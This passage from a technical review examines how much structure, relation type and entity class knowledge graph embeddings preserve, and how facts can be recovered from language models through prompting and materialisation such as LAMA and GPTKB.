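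The counts also depend on the threshold. Yip and colleagues kept every pair with a normalised score of at least 0.5. At three hops, the reconstructions from HOPE, LLE and Laplacian Eigenmaps missed almost no real edges but each added more than 100,000 false ones, which suggests that 0.5 was too lenient for these methods. A stricter threshold would have removed false edges, but also some real ones.

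A few large subgraphs probably dominate these averages. A graph with 4 nodes has only 12 possible directed edges, yet Node2vec added an average of 40 at one hop. The largest one-hop subgraph had 111 nodes. At two hops, HOPE added an average of 59,889 edges to subgraphs that had an average of 250.

Some of the published figures cannot all describe the same subgraphs:

- SDNE is missing 19,905 edges on average at three hops, but the average subgraph has only 16,595 edges to lose.
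- HOPE is missing 3,352 nodes on average at three hops but only one edge. Each of those nodes had at least one edge in the original, and an edge joins only two nodes, so at least 1,676 edges must be missing as well.
- HOPE's three-hop precision is 0.99 for the top 10% of the rebuilt graph and 0.24 for the top 20%. The top 20% includes the top 10%, so its precision cannot be below about 0.49.

The averages may cover different sets of subgraphs, but *RESTORE* does not mention this. The second discrepancy hardly affects the 13% estimate, which falls only to 12% if 1,676 edges are removed from HOPE's correct ones. SDNE's results are harder to interpret because it has the best three-hop MAP but by far the most missing edges. This is possible if Yip and colleagues used the MAP formula that ignores edges below the threshold.

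### Type and direction in RESTORE

Yip and colleagues left out relation types, which they considered a separate classification problem with very many labels. So even a perfect score would not show whether a smartphone is a kind of telephone or a part of one.

The decoded graph may also lose the direction of its edges. The decoding algorithm that Yip and colleagues give for Node2vec scores two nodes by the dot product of their vectors. Like DistMult's score, the dot product is the same in either order, so the algorithm must accept both Ana → Ben and Ben → Ana or reject both. Laplacian Eigenmaps has the same limitation in the graph-embedding library gemben, because gemben makes the graph undirected before embedding it and then scores each pair of nodes by distance.

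HOPE can represent direction if the decoder uses its vectors as intended. In *Asymmetric Transitivity Preserving Graph Embedding*, Ou, Cui and colleagues designed it to give each node a source vector and a target vector, as in the reply to the triangle theorem, so Ana → Ben and Ben → Ana can have different scores. Yip and colleagues seem to have used the intended decoder, because their one-hop reconstruction from HOPE added only one edge for every three real ones. A symmetric decoder would normally have added the reverse of all three.

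Failure to recover direction cannot explain most of the invented edges. A decoder that found every link at three hops but always returned it in both directions would add at most 16,595 edges, about 15% of the number HOPE added.

A better test would score the two directions separately. *Node Representation Learning for Directed Graphs* (2018) computes one precision for a node's outgoing edges and another for its incoming edges, then combines them with a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if either value is. If an embedding recovers everyone Carl employs but nobody who employs Carl, its score for Carl is close to zero, whereas an ordinary average would be about one half.

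### Does HOPE keep more of the meaning?

*RESTORE* also concludes that factorisation methods such as HOPE are better at preserving semantic information, while deep learning methods such as SDNE are better at preserving structure. Yip and colleagues used eight collections of word pairs, six made for testing similarity and two for analogies. They measured the Euclidean distance between the vectors of the two words in each pair and treated a lower average as better. HOPE averaged 0.14, 0.17 and 0.11 at one, two and three hops, and SDNE averaged 2.26, 3.04 and 3.31.

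This measure depends on the scale of the vectors. Halving every vector halves every distance and doubles the apparent quality, even though the nodes keep their relative positions and the published dot-product decoder, which normalises its scores, would rebuild the same graph. If all the vectors collapsed to a single point, every distance would be zero and the semantic score would be perfect, but the embedding would contain no information about any word.

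HOPE's vectors are short for a reason unrelated to meaning. HOPE scores each pair by adding up the directed paths between them, with a weight of β for a path of one step, β² for two steps, and so on. Yip and colleagues set β to 0.01. For a graph containing only the edge Ana → Ben, the score is 0.01, and HOPE splits it into a source value of 0.1 for Ana and a target value of 0.1 for Ben. Their full vectors are then (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the distance between them is

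√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

This happens to equal HOPE's published one-hop average. With β = 0.04, the distance would double, even though the graph is the same.

The similarity collections include human ratings of how alike the two words are, but the measure does not use them. An embedding's score improves as much when two unrelated words move closer together as when two synonyms do. GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, averaged 1.49 in the same comparison. By this measure, HOPE's two-dimensional embeddings of four-node graphs hold about ten times as much meaning as GloVe. Each word also had its own separately trained embedding. If the two vectors in a pair came from different embeddings, the distance between them means little, because nothing aligns the axes of separate training runs.

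A fair test would check whether pairs that people rate as more similar are closer together in the embedding than pairs they rate as less similar, because this comparison does not depend on scale. Without such a test, there is no semantic evidence for the proposed division between structure and meaning. The structural evidence is mixed, because HOPE had the best reconstruction at one hop and SDNE was the only deep learning method in the study.

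### Inverting an embedding

Scoring pairs with a dot product may underestimate what an embedding contains, since the training method may have stored the edges in a less obvious form. In *DeepWalking Backwards*, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by looking for a graph that would produce the same embedding under the same training method, then comparing that graph with the original.

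They studied DeepWalk, which samples random walks on a graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often occur close together on them. To avoid the randomness, they used a variant called NetMF, which computes the chances directly. For a walk that starts at one node, NetMF takes the probability of being at another node after each of 1 to T steps, averages these, and divides by the second node's share of all edge ends in the graph. The result is how much more often than chance the two nodes occur together. In matrix form,

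M = log max(1, (v/T) Σᵣ (D⁻¹A)ʳ D⁻¹), with r running from 1 to T,

where A is the table of edges, D holds each node's number of links and v is the sum of those numbers. NetMF then keeps only the k strongest components of M, which give each node a vector of k numbers.

Chanpuriya and colleagues prove that the process loses nothing in an ideal case, where the embedding keeps all n components for n nodes and T grows without limit. The exact table of edges then follows from M and the total number of edges, provided that the graph is connected, does not split into two groups with links only between them, and has a table of full rank. Practical embeddings are far from this ideal, since k is often 128 or 256 and T is usually 10. An algorithm based on the proof did poorly at those settings.

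Their second algorithm uses optimisation:

1. Give every possible edge the same probability, chosen so that the expected number of edges is right.
2. Compute the matrix M for this graph of probabilities.
3. Measure how far it is from the k-component matrix of the original embedding.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference, and repeat up to 500 times.
5. Draw each edge at random according to its final probability.

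The algorithm receives only the embedding and the total number of edges in the original graph, so, unlike a trained decoder, it cannot store the graph in its own parameters.

On six real networks with about 1,000 to 10,600 nodes, the algorithm found graphs whose embeddings closely matched the originals at every dimension tested. The graphs themselves could be very different. Chanpuriya and colleagues report a relative error in the table of edges of nearly 1 for many low-dimensional embeddings. Since the two graphs have about the same number of edges, the error equals

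√(2(1 − s)),

where s is the share of edges they have in common. An error of 1 therefore means that about half of the rebuilt edges are wrong. The error fell as the number of dimensions grew, but only up to a point.

Other properties survived to different degrees:

| Property | In the rebuilt graph |
|---|---|
| Individual edges | Many wrong at low dimensions, fewer at high ones |
| Number of triangles | Very different at low dimensions |
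| Average path length | Close to the original throughout |
| Separation of communities | Mostly kept, with negligible error above 128 dimensions |
| Usefulness for predicting node labels | Almost the same as the original |

To measure separation, they counted the links leaving a known community relative to its size. In some cases the rebuilt communities were even more separate than the real ones. For the last row, they embedded the rebuilt graph and trained a classifier on the new vectors. This classifier was as accurate as one trained on the original embedding when they used the edge probabilities, but less accurate when they first drew definite edges.

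These results explain how node2vec, a close relative of DeepWalk, could reconstruct graphs poorly in Goyal and Ferrara's tests but predict labels best. A node's label often depends on its community, and random walks tend to stay within a community regardless of its exact edges. Here, two graphs with different numbers of triangles have nearly the same embedding, which is a different problem from the triangle theorem's limit on what certain decoders can produce.

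The result is also stronger evidence of loss than a failed probe, since the probe may just have been too weak. When two different graphs have the same embedding, no decoder can tell from the vectors alone which graph produced them. But the embeddings in these experiments were only very similar, so small differences could in principle still identify the original. A decoder with outside knowledge, such as how many triangles social networks usually have, might also reject the wrong graph. *DeepWalking Backwards* covers only undirected graphs without relation types.

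### Exact embeddings in few dimensions

The lost edges would have fitted into much shorter vectors. Nakis, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *How Low Can You Go?*, trained embeddings for reconstruction alone and searched for the smallest number of dimensions that gave no errors. Each node i again has a source vector xᵢ and a target vector yᵢ, and the decoder accepts a link from i to j if

‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ < β,

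where β is now a radius that all nodes share.

The search starts with many dimensions and trains the embeddings until they reconstruct the graph exactly. It then projects them into fewer dimensions and retrains, using binary search to choose the next number of dimensions to try.

| Network | Nodes | Directed? | Dimensions for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2,708 | no | 6 |
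| PubMed (citations) | 19,717 | no | 14 |
| Facebook sample | 4,039 | yes | 20 |
| Votes on Wikipedia | 7,115 | yes | 41 |
| Amazon products | 334,863 | no | 13 |

These are upper limits, since training can get stuck before it finds a smaller solution. Distances have a slight advantage over dot products. Squaring both sides of the condition and expanding it gives

β² − ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yⱼ‖² + 2xᵢ · yⱼ > 0,

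and the left side is itself a dot product of vectors with two more coordinates. A dot-product decoder therefore needs at most two dimensions more than a distance decoder, and Nakis and colleagues prove that it never needs fewer.

Cora was also one of the six networks in *DeepWalking Backwards*. Six dimensions are enough to store all its edges, so the errors in NetMF embeddings with many more dimensions come from the training objective rather than too few dimensions. NetMF is designed to preserve how often nodes occur together on random walks, and many different sets of edges produce similar frequencies.

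Exact reconstruction is also a weak achievement because the exact embedding of Cora takes more numbers than a plain list of its edges. Cora has about 5,280 edges, so the list needs about 10,560 node numbers. The embedding has two vectors of six numbers for each of 2,708 nodes. That is about 32,500 numbers, roughly three times as many as the list, and each may need many digits.

When Nakis and colleagues compressed Cora below six dimensions, the rebuilt graph became denser, with extra links and shorter paths. Extra links were also the main kind of error in *RESTORE*'s three-hop results.

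### Rebuilding typed triples

Privacy research provides a test that includes relation types. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. In FedE, a federated learning system for knowledge graphs, each organisation sends its entity vectors to a central server, which averages them. *Efficient Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs via Privacy-preserving Relation Embedding Aggregation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a dishonest server could use those vectors to reconstruct an organisation's private triples.

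The server first obtains a key from a second client that cooperates with it: a list of entities and relations with their vectors. It can then identify the target's entities by finding the most similar vectors in the key. For relations, it works out which vector would best fit a given head and tail. In TransE, where head plus relation should equal tail, this is

r′ = t − h.

The server compares r′ with the relation vectors in the key and chooses the one closest in direction. If Carl employs Ana, Ana's vector minus Carl's should point in the same direction as the vector for "employs". Swapping the two people reverses the difference, so the method is sensitive to who employs whom as well as to the type of relation.

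Zhang and colleagues divided FB15k-237, the subset of Freebase, among three clients and varied how much of the key the server had:

| Share of the key | Entities recovered | Triples recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 6% |
| 50% | 48% | 20% |
| 100% | 97% | 74% |

Triples are harder to recover because the server has to get both entities and the relation right. With the full key, it would identify both entities in about 94% of triples if errors at the two ends were independent. A triple recovery rate of 74% then implies that it also got the relation right in roughly four out of five of those cases, so the vectors preserve much of the information about relation types.

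The recovery rate counts only correct triples, so it does not show whether the server could distinguish linked entities from unlinked ones. For any two entities, some relation vector in the key will be the closest to t − h, so a decoder could assign a relation to every ordered pair. In FB15k-237, this would return about 211 million triples, almost 800 times as many as the training set contains, without lowering the recovery rate.

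The attack also depends heavily on the key. Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative system in which clients share relation vectors instead of entity vectors. Even when they also gave the server the target's entity vectors, without the names, it recovered only 0.35% of one client's triples and 1.5% of its entities. The vectors still preserved the graph's geometry, but the server could not match them to entities.

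Other work requires a model to produce a whole typed graph. Thanapalasingam, van Krieken and colleagues (2023), in *IntelliGraphs*, created five collections of small knowledge graphs that obey logical rules. The task is to generate new graphs that are both likely and valid under those rules. Their three baselines built on knowledge graph embeddings could not capture the rules. *Autoregressive Models for Knowledge Graph Generation* (2026) reports that between 76% and 100% of the graphs these baselines generated were empty, and attributes the failure to scoring each triple independently. A valid graph may contain only a few of the many possible triples, so each triple is improbable on its own, and a model that scores them one at a time tends to leave them all out. Because the task is to generate new graphs, an empty result does not show that the embeddings had lost the triples they were trained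 on.

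## Do knowledge graph embeddings keep what kind of thing each entity is?

Rebuilding a graph's edges does not establish whether the vectors record that Ana is a person and not a company. An embedding can learn an entity's class only from the triples. Good link prediction doesn't show that it has done so, even though predicting someone's birthplace would seem to require some ability to distinguish places from other entities. A model can predict many links correctly without making that distinction, and the early benchmarks made this easy.

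### Leaked answers in the early benchmarks

FB15k, an early subset of Freebase, has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. Freebase stores many facts twice, once in each direction. For example, one triple links a television genre to a programme, and another links the programme to its genre. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model has effectively been trained on the answer.

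*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) used Freebase's list of reverse relations to count these copies. In FB15k, 338,340 of the 483,142 training triples form reverse pairs, and 70.3% of the test triples have their reverse in the training set. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020) puts the leak at about 81% and also mentions duplicates, in which a different relation joins the same two entities in the same order. The figure is about 94% for WN18, a benchmark built from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Fourteen of WN18's 18 relations form seven reverse pairs, such as "has part" and "part of", so (Europe, has part, Estonia) implies (Estonia, part of, Europe).

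Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) showed in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that a system can exploit the leak without any vectors. Their "inverse model" searches the training set for pairs of relations that are each other's reverse. For each test triple, it looks for the swapped copy and moves the matching entities to the top of the ranking. If it finds no copy, it picks a random rank. Rossi and colleagues report that this program achieved state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks.

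An embedding can exploit the leak to score well on FB15k without representing which entity is the head. Suppose the training set contains (a film, directed by, Ana) and the test set contains (Ana, director of, the same film). If DistMult gives both relations the same vector, the two triples get the same score, because the score doesn't depend on the order of head and tail.

Toutanova and Chen removed the reverse relations from FB15k to make FB15k-237, which kept 237 of the 1,345 relations. Dettmers and colleagues did the same to WN18 to make WN18RR, which kept 11 of the 18. In *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021) cite Akrami and colleagues, who found that link prediction scores fell significantly after such cleaning. The cleaning also removed relations that join every possible head to every possible tail, which a model can predict without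 any information about the individual entities.

The newer benchmarks also have faults. Rossi and colleagues note that 212 entities in the WN18RR test set never appear in training, so about 6.7% of the test facts are impossible to predict. YAGO3-10, a larger graph, seems free of the old problem because the inverse model does poorly on it.

### Rules, connections and frequencies

Researchers often credit the success of embeddings to their ability to learn logical rules. In *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) question this and distinguish rule learning, which they call motif learning, from two alternatives. Network learning uses which entities are linked but not the relation types, and unstructured statistical learning uses neither.

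A model could correctly answer the query (Ben, lives in, ?) with London in several ways. It could apply a learned rule that children usually live where their parents live. It could rely on the many links between Ben's neighbours in the graph and London, whatever relations those links represent. Or it could choose London because London is the most common tail of "lives in". This last method would also rank other places above people and companies, since only places appear as tails of that relation. The ranking would look as though the model had learned which entities were places, even if Ben's own vector were random.

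Learning reverse pairs counts as rule learning, because "if A has part B, then B is part of A" is a rule. An embedding that does well on FB15k may have learned rules, but they are the simplest kind, and a search through the training triples finds them just as well.

### Broad classes and kinds of scientist

To test for classes directly, Jain and colleagues ignored the link predictions and examined the entity vectors. They used five link prediction models: TransE, RESCAL, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, which passes the vectors through a convolutional neural network. The sixth method was RDF2vec, which learns from random walks as node2vec does but includes the relation names. The graphs were YAGO3-10 and FB15k-237, and the labels came from three levels of the class hierarchy of YAGO, a large public graph:

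- Level 1 separates people, organisations, bodies of water and products.
- Level 2 divides these further, for example people into artists, politicians, scientists, officeholders and writers.
- Level 3 divides them again, for example scientists into ten kinds, including physicists, chemists and linguists.

Jain and colleagues trained nearest-neighbour, random forest and small neural network classifiers on 80% of the entities and tested them on the rest. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. On YAGO3-10, every classifier did very well at level 1 and worse at level 2. For the kinds of scientist at level 3, F1 fell below 20 out of 100. No embedding method was clearly better or worse than the others. Scores on FB15k-237 showed the same decline but were generally higher, which they attribute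 to its larger number of relations.

They also ran four clustering algorithms, which group nearby vectors without using labels. Even when given the number of groups to find, the algorithms did worse than the classifiers. Members of a class therefore do not always lie close together, even where a trained classifier can identify them.

### Was the information in the graph?

F1 could be low because the embeddings lost the classes or because the graph never contained them. To find out which, Jain and colleagues ran SDType, an older method that works on the graph itself. For each relation attached to an entity, in either direction, SDType calculates how common each class is among entities with that relation. It then averages these shares across the relations to get a probability for each class. For example, if 60% of entities with the relation "composed" and 20% of those with "born in" are artists,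 an entity with both relations gets a 40% probability of being an artist.

SDType was competitive with the embeddings, especially at level 3. Jain and colleagues conclude that the graph contains class information that the embeddings did not capture.

Jain and colleagues' own analysis of YAGO3-10 makes this conclusion less secure. Classes at level 1 have largely different relations, but at level 3 hardly any relation is unique to one class, because people have a birthplace and a citizenship whatever their profession. Relations that would distinguish an artist from a politician are missing or very sparse. If physicists and chemists have the same relations, SDType can't tell them apart. When SDType and an embedding have similarly low F1 scores, the graph probably contains too little information to separate the classes. SDType has to do clearly better to show that the embedding lost information,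 and they report that the embeddings often did do worse for a majority of entities.

SDType ignores the entity at the other end of each link, so it also doesn't give an upper limit on the type information in the graph. Even if every scientist had the relations "won" and "works at", a prize for chemistry or a job at a physics laboratory would reveal a scientist's field. A classifier trained on the complete triples would be a better comparison.

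Some narrow classes in Freebase, such as musical instruments and television programmes, do form clear clusters in the embeddings. Jain and colleagues found that these classes have a few incoming relations that other classes lack.

### Wrong answers of the right kind

Another way to look for classes is to examine a model's wrong answers. The classes that an ontology permits as a relation's head and tail are its domain and range. *Sem@K* introduces a measure of the same name for the share of a model's K highest-ranked answers that respect these limits:

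Sem@K = (1/|B|) Σ_q (1/K) Σ_q′ c(q, q′).

B is the set of test queries, q is one query, and q′ runs over the K triples the model ranks highest for q. The function c is 1 if the head and tail of q′ both belong to a permitted class, and 0 otherwise.

In one example, DistMult had to complete (?, has capital, Maputo), where the answer is Mozambique. After 30 passes through the training data, its ten best answers were all countries, but Mozambique was not among them, so Hits@10 was 0 and Sem@10 was 1. After 400 passes, the top ten contained Mozambique and five other countries, along with Africa, two airports and Maputo itself. Hits@10 rose to 1, while Sem@10 fell to 0.6 if only countries count as valid.

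The same trade-off appeared across whole benchmarks. On a version of FB15k-237 with class labels, DistMult and ComplEx reached their best Sem@K within a few training passes. Their Sem@K then fell while MRR kept rising. TransE's Sem@K also peaked early but then held steady.

Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of models. The results below come from subsets of two versions of YAGO. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute each entity's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors.

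| Model | MRR, YAGO3-37K | Sem@10, YAGO3-37K | MRR, YAGO4-19K | Sem@10, YAGO4-19K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.184 | 0.988 | 0.749 | 0.843 |
| ComplEx | 0.430 | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.479 |
| ConvE | 0.493 | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| R-GCN | 0.115 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.727 |
| CompGCN | 0.399 | 0.996 | 0.907 | 0.862 |

ComplEx has a higher MRR than TransE on both graphs but a lower Sem@10. On YAGO3-37K, R-GCN has the lowest MRR in the table but nearly the highest Sem@10. CompGCN does well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to give up one for the other.

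A low Sem@10 may do little harm when the first answer is right, as it is for ComplEx in 88.1% of queries on YAGO4-19K. The queries in which the first answer is wrong are more informative. ComplEx has a Sem@1 of 0.923, so if correct answers always have a permitted class, only about 35% of its wrong first answers have one. The same calculation for TransE, with a Hits@1 of 0.651 and a Sem@1 of 0.975, gives about 93%.

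*Sem@K* suggests a geometric reason. TransE's best answers all come from the region around a single point, where entities of the same class tend to gather. ComplEx has no such point, so entities with quite different vectors can all score well.

A high Sem@K shows less about the entity vectors than a successful classifier does, because it also depends on the relation's vector and the scoring function, and the permitted classes are often as broad as "person" or "place". In the small graph of Ana, Ben and Carl, everyone is a person, so even random vectors would get a perfect score. For graphs without a stated domain and range, one variant accepts any entity that already appears in the same position of the same relation. Another variant gives partial credit based on the class hierarchy. If the relation "director" requires a film as its head, a television programme scores 0.5 and a park scores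 0.

### Similar entities and nearby vectors

Recommender systems and other applications often rely on the assumption that similar entities have similar vectors. This requires embeddings to place similar films closer together than dissimilar ones, as well as separate films from people. Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, using eight embedding methods on six graphs.

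They first measured how similar two entities are in the graph itself, by dividing the number of triples the entities share by the number of distinct triples they have between them. In their example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar, but they live in different cities and have different friends. They share one triple out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. A second version follows paths of two steps and ignores the entity in the middle. Bob and Julie both live in a city in Germany, both live in a city in Baden-Württemberg, and both have a friend who works for Vodafone. They share three paths out of six, so their similarity is 0.5.

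For every entity, Hubert and colleagues listed its nearest neighbours in the graph and its nearest neighbours in the embedding. They compared vectors by the angle between them, which, unlike the distances in *RESTORE*'s semantic test, does not change when the vectors shrink. Their score for the agreement between lists S and T of length k is

RBO = (1/k) Σ |S₁:d ∩ T₁:d| / d, with d running from 1 to k,

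where S₁:d means the first d entries of S. For the lists (Ben, Carl, Dan) and (Carl, Ben, Eli), the shares in common at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 2/3, so the score is about 0.56.

The results for ten neighbours, using the one-step measure of similarity, include these:

| Model | MRR, FB15k-237 | Agreement, FB15k-237 | MRR, YAGO4-19K | Agreement, YAGO4-19K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.240 | 0.178 | 0.762 | 0.301 |
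| DistMult | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.809 | 0.350 |
| TuckER | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.897 | 0.461 |
| ConvE | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| BoxE | 0.299 | 0.261 | 0.895 | 0.146 |
| RDF2vec | – | 0.033 | – | 0.154 |

On YAGO4-19K, BoxE predicts links almost as well as ConvE but has the lowest agreement of all eight methods. RDF2vec does poorly partly because its vectors mix similarity with relatedness. It places the USA near Washington, D.C., although a country and a city have few triples in common.

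Agreement also varies by class. For baseball players in FB15k-237, it is 0.631 with TuckER and 0.146 with TransE. TransE does better than TuckER on Spanish municipalities in YAGO4-19K (0.636 against 0.551) but much worse on music playlists (0.325 against 0.627).

For each model, Hubert and colleagues also correlated MRR with agreement across the six graphs. With the one-step measure, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 for ten neighbours, but from −0.08 to 0.59 for a hundred. They conclude that picking the best link predictor is a poor strategy when a task depends on similarity. But each correlation rests on only six points, and it shows whether the graphs that suit a model for link prediction also suit it for similarity, not how one model compares with another. BoxE's result on YAGO4-19K is more direct evidence for their advice.

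Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the embeddings lost information, because there is no accepted definition of similarity in a graph. A sparse graph's own similarity ranking may also be partly arbitrary. An entity in YAGO4-19K appears in about three training triples on average, so many pairs of entities probably have exactly the same similarity, and their order means little.

### Classes defined by a single pattern

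A class such as "physicist" depends on many facts at once, so when a classifier fails, we can't tell which of them the vectors have lost. In *The RDF2vec Family of Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, Portisch and Paulheim used classes that each depend on one pattern in the graph, such as people who have a child, people born in New York City, people who play for a basketball team, and people with at least two awards. For each class they collected equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They tested 12 variants of RDF2vec and seven other embeddings. They trained six types of classifier on the vectors and reported the best result.

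On DBpedia, every embedding beat guessing on every pattern, and many accuracies exceeded 90%. But a classifier can often recognise a class by a property that is correlated with it. For example, LeBron James plays for a basketball team, and he also has a recorded playing position. In this test, 95.6% of the basketball players have a recorded position, compared with 13.6% of the ordinary non-members. A classifier that detects only whether someone has a position would therefore be right (95.6 + 86.4) / 2 = 91% of the time, without any information about the class of the team.

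One variant of RDF2vec shows how strong such cues are. It removes the relation names from the walks, leaving only the entities, so it can do only what Douglas and colleagues call network learning, yet it still reached 94.6% on the basketball class.

Portisch and Paulheim therefore also built a synthetic graph, with mostly random links and far fewer accidental cues. On the pattern behind the basketball class (having a given relation to any member of a given class), TransE's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 61.5%, and the best embedding reached only 67.3%. On the pattern behind "born in New York City" (having a given relation to one particular entity), DistMult, ComplEx and RESCAL all scored 100%. Their vectors make individual links easy to read, but not the class of the entity at the other end. No embedding exceeded 67% on any pattern that requires counting, such as "at least two".

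Two of the patterns depend on direction. In one, the members are the entities at the head of a given relation, such as people who have a recorded child. Ordinary non-members have no recorded child. Hard non-members also have none, but are recorded as somebody's child. In the small graph, Ana is only a parent, so she is a member, while Carl is only a child, so he is a hard non-member. A classifier that detects a link of the right type but not its direction can rule out the ordinary non-members but not the hard ones.

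| Embedding | Accuracy, ordinary non-members | Accuracy, hard non-members |
|---|---|---|
| RDF2vec | 91.5% | 68.1% |
| RDF2vec, order-aware | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| TransE | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| RESCAL | 96.6% | 83.0% |
| DistMult | 87.4% | 64.6% |
| ComplEx | 86.2% | 65.1% |
| RotatE | 76.8% | 61.8% |

These figures cover all of DBpedia, including books, films and cities as well as people. The two versions of RDF2vec use the same walks, but only the order-aware one accounts for whether a relation comes before or after an entity. This makes little difference in the ordinary cases but adds 21 percentage points in the hard ones. DistMult's 64.6% is above chance even though its score ignores direction, probably because of accidental cues. For instance, people with recorded children may tend to be older or more famous than people known only as somebody's child.

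ComplEx and RotatE can represent the direction of a relation, but their entity vectors performed no better than DistMult's here. The vectors might still contain the information in a form that can be read only together with the relation's vector, which the classifiers did not receive. The models may also have been poorly trained, since Portisch and Paulheim used the software's default settings, and RotatE did no better than guessing on most of the synthetic patterns.

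## Can a knowledge graph be rebuilt from a model's answers?

Researchers can recover facts from a language model by asking it questions. The model has no table of entity vectors to decode, so it acts as its own decoder. If it answers correctly and guessing can't explain the answer, it must contain the fact and use it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, because another question might have produced the right answer.

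### Filling in blanks

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the best-known early test of this kind. LAMA has one template per relation. Inserting the head entity gives a sentence such as "Dante was born in ____", and the model ranks about 21,000 words for the blank. The largest part of LAMA uses 34,039 Wikidata triples with 41 relations. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, ranked the right word first in 32.3% of cases. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with".

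Petroni and colleagues considered these scores a lower bound on BERT's factual knowledge, since a better template might retrieve more facts. But a program that always answered with each relation's most common tail would score 22%.

Like link prediction, LAMA tests only part of rebuilding a graph, and its answers are always single words. *REAP* (2026) notes that LAMA assumes exactly one answer per query, while the later LM-KBC challenges accept none, one or several. Only the LM-KBC format would let a model answer that Ben employs nobody.

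### Guesses that follow the wording

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how far BERT relies on common answers. In LAMA, a relation's five most common tails account for 48% of its triples on average. Their second test, WIKI-UNI, has the same 41 relations, but every tail of a relation is equally common, so the top five account for only 8%. BERT-large's predictions barely changed. Its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

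With the head entity also hidden, BERT's prompt was "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, BERT's answers to these empty templates had a correlation above 0.6 with its answers when the names were included. Much of each answer therefore came from the wording of the template.

This helps explain some odd results in the search for better templates. When the test asks where someone worked, the template "x used to work in y" scores 11.0% on LAMA, while "x was born in y" scores 40.3%. The second template expresses the wrong relation, but the places it elicits from the model match the most common answers in the test more closely.

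Still, BERT did more than guess. A program that gave the same answer to every question about a relation would score about 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT's result. WIKI-UNI also gives obscure places as much weight as Paris or London, so less familiar facts may explain part of the fall in accuracy.

### Prompts that contain the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tried to raise the lower bound by training the prompt itself. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the template's words with a few trainable vectors. An optimiser adjusts these vectors, but not BERT's own weights, until BERT gives the right tails for a set of training triples that don't appear in LAMA. This raised the LAMA score of BERT-base, a smaller version, from 31.1% to 48.6%.

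Zhong and colleagues then trained prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which cannot contain any facts. OptiPrompt still got some answers right. In most of these cases, it had found vectors that made the random network output the relation's most common tail, but some of its correct answers were other tails. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) cites a second group that also retrieved facts from random models.

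A prompt of five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers, so it can store patterns from the training triples, just as a trained decoder can store a graph. Some of these patterns are simple enough to learn without a language model. A classifier that only counts words in the head entity's name scored 24.6% on LAMA. It learned, for example, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

To separate the two sources, Zhong and colleagues marked 10,546 LAMA triples as easy because this classifier or a BERT retrained from random weights could predict them.

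| Prompt | Easy triples | Hard triples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The easy triples make up less than a third of LAMA but account for roughly three-fifths of OptiPrompt's improvement. The gain on the hard triples is better evidence that BERT contains facts the hand-written templates failed to retrieve, although a stronger control might predict some of those triples too. Trained probes have the same problem and also need controls.

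### GPTKB: letting the model choose the facts

LAMA can only find facts that its designers thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, instead let the model's own answers determine the next questions:

1. Ask the model for triples about one entity. They started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who described a forerunner of hyperlinks in 1945.
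2. Have the model pick out the named entities among the tails.
3. Ask for triples about each new entity, and repeat.
4. Merge duplicate entities, relation names and classes.

They ran this on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and stopped after ten rounds. The result, GPTKB, cost $3,500. A later run on GPT-4.1, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, describe, produced 100 million triples for $14,000. The newest version, from Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, is smaller but more accurate:

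| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Relation names after merging | 567,000 | 207,633 |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 94.5% |
| Triples judged false | 7% | 2.0% |

The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. In 2024, a second language model compared 1,000 triples with short excerpts from web search results. It classed 61% as only plausible, perhaps often because the excerpts were inconclusive. In 2026, people checked 200 triples against evidence from the web, and an automatic judge rated 1,000 and found 92.8% true. The judge was also given a description of each head entity. Without the descriptions, its figure dropped to 80.0%, so some of the improvement comes from making clear which entity a triple is about.

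### One entity, five names

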